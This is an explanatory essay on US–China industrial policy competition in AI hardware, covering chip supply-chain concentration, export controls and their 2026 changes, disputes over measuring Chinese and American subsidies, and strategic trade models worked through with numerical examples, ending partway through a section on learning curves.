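# US–China industrial policy competition in AI hardware and what it costs each side

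## What AI hardware is, and what the two governments have done

AI hardware is the physical equipment used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It consists of chips, the memory beside them, and the data centres that house, cool and power them. Accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, do most of the calculation. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known American accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend series the best-known Chinese ones. Buyers want accelerators for compute, the amount of AI calculation that hardware can deliver.

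The United States and China both use industrial policy on this equipment. Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has, through subsidies, tax relief, public purchases, tariffs or export restrictions. Each government's measures affect companies in both countries. A US ban on selling a chip to China takes revenue from Nvidia and leaves a Chinese AI company with a slower or more expensive substitute. A Chinese subsidy for a memory factory can lower the price an American data centre pays for memory while taking customers from an American memory maker. How much a measure costs, and who bears that cost, depends heavily on which step of production it affects.

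### How an accelerator gets made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Huawei first decide what the chip should compute, then turn that into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. They use electronic design automation software, which simulates the circuit and checks the layout against the factory's rules before anyone pays for a production run. Nvidia does not own a chip factory.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for outside designers. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry in the world and SMIC the largest in China. The foundry coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, etches, adds new material, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers over several months. Foundries name each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process with denser transistors, and chips from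 nodes of 28 nanometres and above usually count as mature. Some chips on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process whatever its yield, so halving the yield doubles the wafer cost of each good chip.

A lithography machine projects the pattern. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. The Dutch government has withheld a licence to export them to China since 2019. SMIC therefore prints its finest features on older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

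A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very short, dense wiring. The packaged accelerators go into servers, and a data centre links thousands of them into one system. A lack of power can delay this last step in the United States, where a typical new generator waits about five years for a grid connection, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's survey of who controls each step. The shares below come from the same survey, with company names added where it gives only a combined figure.

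| Step | Leading supplier | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | about 86% |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% together |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 92% |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | about 57% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
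| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | 63% together |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China | 99% |

The fabrication figure is the least reliable of these because it comes from a 2021 publication. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably somewhat lower now.

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000. Packaging, where one company has 90% of the market, scores at least 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. HBM scores 4,174 and cloud services score 1,410. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

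The leading companies in chip fabrication, lithography, memory and packaging are based outside both the United States and China. The United States still has power over them through its foreign direct product rule, which claims authority over some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or software. A Taiwanese foundry that depends on American tools can therefore need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. China's leverage comes mostly from refined minerals.

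A concentrated step can hurt buyers through a higher price or through lost supply, and Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result. Write C for the unit cost of a product, p for the price of one input and θ for that input's share of the cost. Then, for small changes,

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

so a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost. Doubling its price would then add roughly a tenth of a percent, which no buyer would notice. Losing the gallium altogether would stop production of any chip that needs it, at least once stockpiles and resale through third countries ran out. HBM is different, since it makes up a large part of an accelerator's cost, and buyers feel its price directly.

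### Moves and replies, 2014 to 2025

China's subsidies began years before the American chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused them. However, the controls may well have enlarged the later rounds of subsidies.

- 2014: China's government launched the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to take ownership stakes in Chinese chip companies. A second phase followed in 2019.
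- 2018 to 2020: Washington put a 25% tariff on Chinese semiconductors, and the US Commerce Department began to cut individual companies off from American technology. It started with the telecoms maker ZTE (briefly) and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, and added Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it extended the Huawei ban to chips that foreign foundries made with American tools, which ended Huawei's orders at TSMC.
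- August 2022: Congress passed the CHIPS Act. It set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States and created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants and chipmaking equipment, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).
- October 2022: The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved from blacklisting companies to controlling whole classes of goods. The new controls covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, along with supplies for Chinese supercomputers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That 2023 rule also tightened the limits, after Nvidia had designed slower chips for China that fell just below them.
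- 2023: China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium.
- May 2024: China opened the third and largest phase of the Big Fund.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment. Within days China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States.
- July 2025: Congress raised the chip tax credit from 25% to 35%. Only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify.
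- August 2025: The US government agreed to turn Intel's CHIPS Act funding into a 9.9% stake in the company.
- November 2025: The two governments began a one-year trade truce. As part of it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. The suspension ran to 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

Under the Intel deal, the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for the shares, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of that, $5.7 billion came from the factory award and $3.2 billion from a defence programme called Secure Enclave. Intel no longer has to meet the construction milestones in its original contract, so Washington gave up its leverage over when Intel builds. It gained some leverage over whether Intel stays in manufacturing, because the government may buy another 5% of the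 company at $20 a share if Intel ever stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business.

### The opening of January 2026 and the closing of November

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an Nvidia accelerator one generation behind the company's best. Officials had been reviewing applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. The change took legal form on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

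TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is just under the limit, and Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is over it at about 36,000.

The licence's conditions protect American buyers as much as American security. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay deliveries to US customers or divert foundry capacity from US users. For each chip model, the total performance shipped to China may not exceed half the total that US customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military users may not have access to them. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment in the United States. Because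 the chips passed through the country for testing, the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Although the US had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was restricting its own companies' purchases. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Beijing was preparing that month to let leading AI firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in all. Each firm had to state how many it wanted and why. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as a temporary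 remedy for a shortage of training compute, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

China was also planning to steer demand with public money. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. State telecoms companies would run most of the network, and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of its core technology, including accelerators. The draft was known only through unnamed sources, and the final version may differ. If the quota survives, Huawei and its Chinese competitors will have a guaranteed market whether or not their chips match Nvidia's.

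In November the American side closed again. Chinese companies had been renting accelerators in foreign data centres, which the existing rules on physical shipments did not clearly prevent. Such centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, on an analyst's estimate that Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) quote in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gave the closing of this route as the purpose of its new rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

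The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes its terms. Anyone supplying controlled chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of companies training frontier models. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

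The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a US-based group. It gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they are making for an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration had never enforced.

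The January policy remained in effect, but trade under it stopped. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips in the H200 family to China and had left them out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters dispatch. Kok and colleagues noted on 25 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Because Beijing and Nvidia also held back sales, the lost revenue is hard to attribute to US controls alone.

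The truce in goods and minerals has lasted longer. On 9 November China extended its side by two months, to 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, AsiaOne, 2026). Under the extension, China will keep waiving export controls on certain critical minerals and suspending a 24% tariff on American goods, but a 10% tariff stays in force. American courts have struck down the US tariffs imposed under emergency powers, and Washington has said it will replace them under a different trade law, so the tariff terms may not last long either.

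### Seven instruments

These measures use seven instruments, and they differ in who pays and in whether the payment ever appears in a public budget.

| Instrument | American use | Chinese use |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | CHIPS Act awards, paid as factories reach agreed milestones | Central and local subsidies to chip companies |
| Tax relief | 35% credit on investment in chip plants and equipment | Income-tax exemptions of up to ten years for makers of chips at 28 nanometres or below |
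| Cheap loans | $5.5 billion to two CHIPS Act recipients | Loans from state-owned banks |
| State equity | 9.9% of Intel | Big Fund stakes in chip companies |
| Public purchase | Secure Enclave, for military chips | Draft data-centre plan with an 80% domestic quota |
| Tariffs | Duty on Chinese semiconductors, 50% since January 2025 | 10% on American goods, with 24% suspended |
| Export controls | Accelerators, HBM, chipmaking equipment, remote access | Gallium, germanium and other minerals |

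Grants are the easiest subsidies to count because each award states a sum. A tax credit has no fixed total because its cost to the Treasury depends on how much companies build. The subsidy in a cheap loan is the difference between the interest the company pays and what a private lender would have charged, which has to be estimated. Equity is harder still to count because the state receives an asset in return. If the Intel shares prove to be worth $8.9 billion or more, the government will have subsidised Intel by less than the headline figure, perhaps by nothing.

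If a purchasing quota makes state-owned telecoms companies pay extra for weaker chips, it can cost the public more than any grant, even though no one records a subsidy. Tariffs raise money for the government, paid by buyers or foreign sellers. Export controls require almost no public spending beyond administration, and their cost appears in company accounts and the price of compute.

### Five kinds of cost

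Estimating what these policies cost requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without them. The costs measured against it fall into five categories.

Public spending is what the state pays out or gives up in tax, less whatever it gets back. A higher cost per unit of compute means the same amount of AI calculation takes more money, because the chips cost more, do less or use more power. Lost sales are revenue a company would have earned without the policy. The company loses less than that revenue because it also saves the expense of making the goods, and less still if another customer buys them. Higher prices for buyers occur when a tariff, a control or a shortage raises what everyone in a market pays, including buyers the policy did not target. Resources wasted on poor projects are the labour, machines and materials used in a factory whose output is worth less than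 what they could have produced elsewhere.

Adding the five together would not give a national total, because they overlap. A failed factory built with a grant counts as both public spending and waste. A higher price is a loss to the buyer but a gain to the seller, unless the seller's own costs have risen.

Much of the overlap comes from transfers, money that moves from one party to another without using up resources. Take an American company planning a $10 billion chip factory that it would build with a 25% tax credit. The credit is worth $2.5 billion. When Congress raises the rate to 35%, the company collects $3.5 billion and builds exactly the same factory. Taxpayers are $1 billion poorer and the company's shareholders $1 billion richer, but the country has used no more steel, machinery or engineers' time than before. The extra billion is a cost to the Treasury and a transfer for the country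 as a whole. (Raising the tax to pay for it does some damage of its own, usually a fraction of the sum.)

Now suppose the company would not have built the plant with a 25% credit but does with a 35% credit, and the plant's output, after running costs, is worth only $6 billion. The country has used $10 billion of labour and equipment that could have made something else, and has received $6 billion of value in return. The $4 billion difference is a real cost, because nobody received it. It is larger than the $3.5 billion credit because the company also lost $0.5 billion of its own money.

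Whether a transfer counts as a national cost also depends on where the recipient lives. Samsung's CHIPS Act award for its Texas factories is about $4.7 billion, or 12.8% of the planned investment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Any amount beyond what Samsung needed to build there is a loss to the United States, though still a transfer globally, because it goes from American taxpayers to shareholders who are mostly outside the country.

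## How much public money each side has spent

Between 2014 and 2023, China spent about $142 billion on its chip industry and the United States committed $39 billion. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, compiled those figures, which Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used in a March 2026 report. Tom's Hardware reported the ratio in *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. South Korea came second in the same comparison, with $55 billion.

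The US figure of $39 billion is the CHIPS Act's money for factories, little of which Washington had paid out by the end of 2023. It excludes the investment tax credit. The Chinese figure stops just before the third phase of the Big Fund, which has roughly $47.5 billion. Adding that would bring China's total to about $190 billion, although the fund invests its capital and may recover some of it.

Including tax breaks narrows the gap a lot. *A New Economic Security Consensus?* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026) cites estimates of €87 billion to €140 billion for China over 2014–2024. It puts the US total at close to €100 billion, of which up to €61 billion is fiscal support between 2022 and 2026. The periods differ and part of the US total was still a projection, but these figures suggest that the two countries are spending on a similar scale.

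### Counting from company accounts

Governments publish their subsidies unevenly, so the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, works from the recipients' accounts. Its MAGIC database covers large manufacturers in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (OECD, 2025) describes how OECD staff measure three kinds of support.

Grants mostly come straight from company reports. For tax concessions, the staff estimate how much tax a company saved through special provisions, which takes some judgement when only certain subsidiaries qualify for a lower rate. Cheap loans need the most guesswork, because the staff have to estimate a market rate for each borrower as the benchmark:

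subsidy = (benchmark rate − rate paid) × debt

Suppose a chipmaker owes 10 billion yuan at 3% and the benchmark interest rate is 5%. The subsidy is 2% of 10 billion, or 200 million yuan a year. The loan itself doesn't count as a subsidy, because the company has to repay it.

MAGIC leaves out state equity, cheap land and cheap energy. The equity gap matters most for chips, since the Big Fund works by buying stakes in companies. Land may matter a good deal too. The International Monetary Fund, which includes it, put China's industrial subsidies across all sectors at about 4% of GDP, as BOFIT's *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026) notes. (BOFIT is the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.)

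The OECD found in its 2026 edition that subsidies to Chinese chip companies reached nearly 10% of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a world average of just over 2% for chip companies. Chip companies worldwide received more public money in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew by 30%, so subsidies fell slightly as a share of revenue.

### Dollars or share of sales

If one country's companies sell far more chips than another's, they can receive more subsidy in total but much less per dollar of sales. American companies account for more than 50% of world chip sales and Chinese companies for 4.5%, according to 2025 industry association data reported by Tom's Hardware.

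Of every $100 of chips sold worldwide, Chinese companies sell $4.50. If their subsidies equal 10% of sales, they receive $0.45. If subsidies worldwide average 2% of sales, all companies together receive $2. Non-Chinese companies then receive the remaining $1.55 on sales of $95.50, or about 1.6% of sales. If American companies receive that average, their subsidies are also about 1.6% of sales.

| Per $100 of world chip sales | Chinese companies | American companies |
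|---|---|---|
| Sales | $4.50 | $50 |
| Subsidy as share of sales | 10% | 1.6% |
| Subsidy received | $0.45 | $0.81 |

China's support is about six times that of the United States as a share of sales, but US support is almost twice as large in dollars. The inputs come from different years and the 1.6% figure for American chip companies is an assumption, so the exact sums are unreliable. However, the United States leads in dollars as long as its chip companies receive more than 0.9% of sales. That seems likely, because North American manufacturers across all the industries MAGIC covers averaged 1.2% in 2024, according to BOFIT.

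The American total is what American companies received, and Washington didn't pay all of it. MAGIC assigns each subsidy to the company's home country, and the OECD notes that US chip companies also receive support in China and Southeast Asia. A Chinese tax break for an American-owned factory in China, for example, would add to the American total. Chinese companies get almost all of their subsidies from Chinese authorities.

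A subsidy's size relative to a company's sales is usually a better measure of its effect on competition than its dollar amount. A subsidy worth 10% of revenue lets a company of any size cut its prices by up to 10% and earn the same profit. Dollar amounts better show what taxpayers have paid, once the money is assigned to the government that spent it.

### The earlier study that counted equity

The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) tried to include state equity. It examined 21 large chip companies and found more than $50 billion of support over 2014–2018. Cheap loans and equity made up a third of that support, according to Sauvage and Steidl (2022) in *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective*.

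Most of the large loan subsidies went to Chinese companies. TechNode (2019) reported that Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, received $3.14 billion in below-market loans, SMIC $695 million and the packaging company JCET $688 million. Some of the equity was hard to trace. For example, Sauvage and Steidl's ownership chart for SMIC runs through several investment vehicles to the Big Fund, and then to the finance ministry, China Mobile and the state tobacco company.

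To value the equity, the OECD estimated the return that private investors would require from a chip company, compared it with the company's actual profit each year, and counted any shortfall as a subsidy. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues object that a new chip factory loses money for years before it makes a profit, so an annual test can make a sound investment look like a subsidy. They also argue that a fund should be judged on its whole portfolio, because a few large gains may offset many losses.

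Both points matter for young companies and venture-style funds, so the 2019 equity figures may be too high. But leaving equity out, as MAGIC does, almost certainly makes the Chinese figures too low. The OECD is working on a new equity measure.

### The Chinese objections

China's commerce ministry called the OECD's 2026 findings on industrial subsidies "one-sided and arbitrary", Li reports in *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as ‘one-sided’*. The ministry said the OECD's definition of a subsidy departs from the World Trade Organization (WTO) consensus, and that the OECD credited Chinese companies' gains solely to subsidies.

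The second complaint is wrong, since the OECD attributed almost 60% of those gains to subsidies. The first has more merit. The WTO's subsidy agreement covers grants, tax relief and government loans, but governments disagree over when a state-owned bank counts as a public body, and most of the cheap loans in MAGIC come from such banks. The WTO's records can't replace the OECD's count because, according to the OECD, 117 WTO members, or 70%, reported no subsidies in 2025.

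Zhu and Guo (2026), researchers at the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Beijing think tank, dispute the OECD's loan calculation in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They say the OECD builds its benchmark by adding a risk premium to China's loan prime rate, as if that were the lowest rate a bank would offer. In March 2026, 48.8% of Chinese loans were priced below the loan prime rate.

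This shows that the prime rate isn't a floor, so the OECD's loan figures may be too high. In the example above, lowering the benchmark from 5% to 4.5% cuts the subsidy from 200 million yuan to 150 million. But the loans weren't necessarily at market rates. Many may be below the prime rate because officials told state banks to lend cheaply.

Zhu and Guo also claim that without the cheap loans, Chinese companies would have received no more subsidy than manufacturers elsewhere. BOFIT's figures for 2024 roughly support this for North America but not for Europe. Chinese companies across all industries received subsidies worth 3.1% of sales, including 1.7 percentage points from cheap loans. The remaining 1.4% compares with total subsidies of 1.2% in North America and about 0.5% in Europe.

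The argument over loans matters less for chips because technology companies borrow relatively little, and the OECD found that cheap loans were not very large in those industries. I expect most of the gap between Chinese and other chip companies would remain if loans were measured against a lower benchmark, although the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

Zhu and Guo also examine cash subsidies to more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies, which peaked at 227 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 176 billion in 2025. SMIC's subsidies fell from nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025, but still equalled 22% of its net profit that year. Zhu and Guo criticise MAGIC for including only 147 Chinese companies, but their own sample leaves out unlisted companies such as Huawei, a gap that matters more for AI hardware.

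They also treat equity finance as a sign that an industry doesn't depend on the state. This is weak evidence for chipmakers, because the Big Fund and local governments supply some of their equity. Subsidies are also getting harder to check. According to the OECD, many Chinese companies that used to list each grant now report only a total.

### Counting policies

Goldberg and colleagues start from governments' announcements. They used text-analysis software to search Global Trade Alert, a database of measures that affect foreign businesses, for industrial policies aimed at chips. After checking the results by hand, they counted 58 policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. China had slightly more national policies than any other country.

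Counting policies gives a small research programme the same weight as the CHIPS Act and, as the OECD points out, inflates the totals of governments that publish each measure separately. It also misses older policies that are still running. The search found nothing for Taiwan, although the OECD's 2019 study identified Taiwan as a major supporter of its chip companies.

Goldberg and colleagues put a dollar value on the policies where they could. They divided each country's spending over the whole period by its average annual GDP, which gave $42 per $1,000 of GDP for China and $51 for South Korea. They concluded that China's spending was not unusual for the size of its economy, and a separate estimate inferred from production costs supported this conclusion.

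China's GDP averaged $12 trillion, so $42 per $1,000 comes to about $500 billion, three and a half times the industry's figure. Only $47 billion of that is the Big Fund. Nearly all the rest is provincial spending estimated by JW Insights, a Chinese market research firm. Goldberg and colleagues don't know how the firm made its estimate or whether it counts Big Fund money twice, and they warn that the Chinese numbers are uncertain.

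The comparison with South Korea also depends heavily on one $72 billion programme from 2021, and it is of little use for judging US spending. Average US GDP over those years was roughly $19 trillion, so the CHIPS Act's $39 billion comes to about $2 per $1,000 of GDP. Relative to GDP, China spent around 20 times as much as the United States, or about six times as much if the industry's estimate of $142 billion is closer to the truth.

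### Local funds, tax holidays and cheap power

Provincial money is the largest unknown in the Chinese total. Beijing usually sets the goals and leaves the provinces to design and fund their own programmes. Goldberg and colleagues found that about two-thirds or more of China's 31 provinces adopted chip policies under each of the last three five-year plans.

Chinese state-owned companies are also adding funds. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan ($737 million) partnership to invest in chip companies (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). The insurer described itself as a provider of "patient capital". Its investment is a subsidy only to the extent that it accepts a lower return than a private investor would, and nobody will know for years whether it has.

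Tax relief is similarly hard to value in advance. The income-tax holiday for advanced chipmakers starts only once a company makes a profit. Companies can also deduct up to 120% of their research spending from taxable income, and they pay no import duty on critical equipment that China can't yet make, according to Duchâtel and Sel. The tax holiday and the deduction overlap, since a company that owes no income tax gains nothing that year from a larger deduction.

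Other subsidies go to the companies that use the chips, so totals for chipmaker subsidies don't include them. The city of Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year, about $15 million, towards the computing costs of companies that provide large AI models. Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes (Qian, Mehra and Liu, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, 2025).

Data centres that use Chinese chips can also get cheaper electricity, which could easily cost more than Beijing's compute subsidy. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save it about 88 million yuan, nearly as much as the whole subsidy for a year.

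### What the American tax credit may cost

The 35% credit is probably the largest American subsidy for chipmaking. Its cost to the Treasury is

cost = 0.35 × q × I

where I is the investment companies have announced and q is the share that they actually build, that qualifies, and that they begin before the deadline at the end of 2026. Companies have broken ground on more than 140 projects since the CHIPS Act, worth over €540 billion, according to industry figures in Duchâtel and Sel. That is roughly $600 billion.

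| Share of announced investment that earns the credit | Cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|
| 100% | $210 billion |
| 50% | $105 billion |
| 25% | $53 billion |

The figure in the top row is an upper limit because companies announce plans that stretch over decades and may drop some of them, land and most research spending don't earn the credit, and plants that opened before 2026 get only 25%.

The official forecast is much lower. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the credit increase in one version of the 2025 bill would cost $8.6 billion over ten years. If that version raised the rate by the full ten points, the committee expected about $86 billion of qualifying investment, and a 35% credit on that investment would cost about $30 billion. If it raised the rate by only five points, the committee expected about $172 billion of investment, and a 35% credit would cost about $60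 billion.

The $30 billion figure looks too low. The memory maker Micron alone has announced $200 billion of investment in the US. If half of that qualified for the credit, Micron would receive $35 billion, more than five times its $6.4 billion in grants. A range of $50 billion to $105 billion seems more plausible, and the estimate of up to €61 billion (about $70 billion) in fiscal support falls within it.

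Adding the $39 billion for factories to that would bring American support to roughly $90 billion to $145 billion. The upper end matches the industry's figure for China, but most of the American money will be paid out after 2023, when China will also be spending the third phase of the Big Fund.

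## Economic models of how one country's subsidies change the other's costs

How much a subsidy harms another country depends on how companies compete and where their buyers live, so the same subsidy can cost a rival country a great deal or nothing. Economists usually start from a model that James Brander and Barbara Spencer published in 1985. As Brander (1995) explains in *Strategic Trade Policy*, two companies, one in each country, sell an identical product to buyers in a third country. Each government first commits to a subsidy per unit. The companies then choose their output at the same time, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition.

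Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each company's unit cost is 40. Write x for one company's output, y for its rival's and s for its subsidy per unit. Then

profit = (100 − x − y − 40 + s) × x

and for any given y, profit is highest at

x = (60 + s − y) / 2

Without subsidies, each company makes 20 units, and neither could earn more by changing its output alone. The price is 60, and each company earns a profit of 20 per unit, or 400 in total. In the table below, a country's income is its company's profit minus the subsidy. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

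| | No subsidies | One country pays 15 a unit | Both pay 12 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20 and 20 | 30 and 15 | 24 and 24 |
| Price | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| Country's income | 400 and 400 | 450 and 225 | 288 and 288 |
| Buyers' gain | 800 | 1,012.5 | 1,152 |
| World total | 1,600 | 1,687.5 | 1,728 |

A subsidy of 15 makes the country 50 better off, even though the subsidy is only a transfer from taxpayers to the company. The company's profit rises from 400 to 900, and taxpayers supply only 450 of the 500 increase. The other 50 comes from the rival, which cuts its output from 20 to 15 because it expects the subsidised company to produce more.

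The company couldn't achieve this by announcing that it would make 30 units. The rival has no reason to believe the announcement, because if it cut back to 15, the company's most profitable output would be 22.5. The subsidy makes 30 units the most profitable choice, provided the government commits to paying it before the companies decide how much to make.

When both governments subsidise, each one's best subsidy is 15 minus a quarter of the other's, so both subsidies settle at 12. Each country's taxpayers spend 288, and their company's profit rises by 176 compared with no subsidies. Buyers gain 352 from the lower price, which is more than the 224 the two exporting countries lose together. World income rises because unsubsidised companies hold back output to keep the price above cost, and the subsidies lead them to produce more.

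### When profit shifting fails

The country's gain of 50 can shrink or disappear once the cost of raising taxes is included. Brander cites estimates that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy $1.17 to $1.56, because taxes distort what people do. With straight-line demand, as in this example, a subsidy benefits the country only if that figure is below about $1.33. At $1.17, the best subsidy drops from 15 to about 5, and the country's gain drops from 50 to about 8.

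Foreign ownership has a similar effect, because some of the profit goes abroad. In the example, no subsidy pays if foreigners own more than a quarter of the company. Profit shifting therefore can't justify Samsung's CHIPS Act award, so the case for it has to rest on other benefits, such as learning or security of supply.

The best subsidy also depends on the number of companies. With two domestic companies against one foreign rival, the best subsidy in the example is zero. With three, the government should tax exports, because a subsidy would mostly make its own companies undercut each other. This is a concern for China, where many provinces run their own chip programmes.

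If new companies can enter until nobody earns more than a normal return, there is no profit to shift. Brander considers this an extreme case, since low-cost companies can stay very profitable while the newest entrant only breaks even. Nvidia and TSMC are probably more like these low-cost companies. Makers of mature chips may be closer to free entry.

Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that if companies set prices instead of quantities, the best policy is generally an export tax rather than a subsidy. Suppose two companies make similar but not identical chips at a unit cost of 40, and the number of chips each sells is 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Without any policy, each charges 60 and makes a profit of 800.

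If one government taxes its company's exports by 3 a unit, that company charges 61.6 and the rival raises its price to 60.4. The country earns 803.5, including the tax. A subsidy of 3 would push both prices down and leave the country with 787.5. The tax works because it commits the company to a higher price, so the rival can safely charge more too.

It is hard to know whether AI hardware companies compete mainly on quantity or on price. A memory maker commits to a factory years before selling the output, which resembles choosing a quantity, while two accelerator companies with unsold stock are closer to choosing prices. The usual case for R&D subsidies looks more robust, because in work by Bagwell and Staiger that Brander describes, it holds under both kinds of competition if research simply lowers average costs.

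A subsidy can also draw scarce staff away from other profitable industries. *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries* (Dixit and Grossman, 1986) models several industries that all need the same limited input, such as scientists, so expanding one means shrinking another. If the industries are alike, a uniform subsidy achieves nothing. The problem is smaller if the country can recruit scientists from abroad, though that shifts some of the loss to the countries they leave.

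Even when a subsidy does pay, the model favours strong companies. With straight-line demand,

best subsidy = a/4 − c/2 + c*/4

where a is the price at which buyers stop buying, c is the company's own unit cost and c* is its rival's. Here that gives 25 − 20 + 10 = 15. If the company's cost were 50 instead of 40, the best subsidy would be only 10. A company therefore has a reason to exaggerate its efficiency when it asks for money. Both governments have nonetheless put large sums into companies that trail TSMC, including Intel and SMIC. Learning by doing offers a better argument for supporting a company that is behind.

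### Learning and spillovers

Chipmakers' costs fall with experience, largely because they learn what causes defects and their yields rise. Suppose unit cost drops by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. A company with half its rival's cumulative output is one doubling behind, so its unit cost is 25% higher (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). With a tenth of the rival's cumulative output, its unit cost is about 110% higher.

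A temporary subsidy can therefore leave a lasting cost gap. In the two-company example, the subsidy of 15 leads to outputs of 30 and 15. If both companies started from nothing, the rival now has half the experience and 25% higher costs. If the subsidy then ends with costs at 40 and 50, the companies sell about 23 and 13 units and earn 544 and 178. The leader's larger sales also keep adding to its experience.

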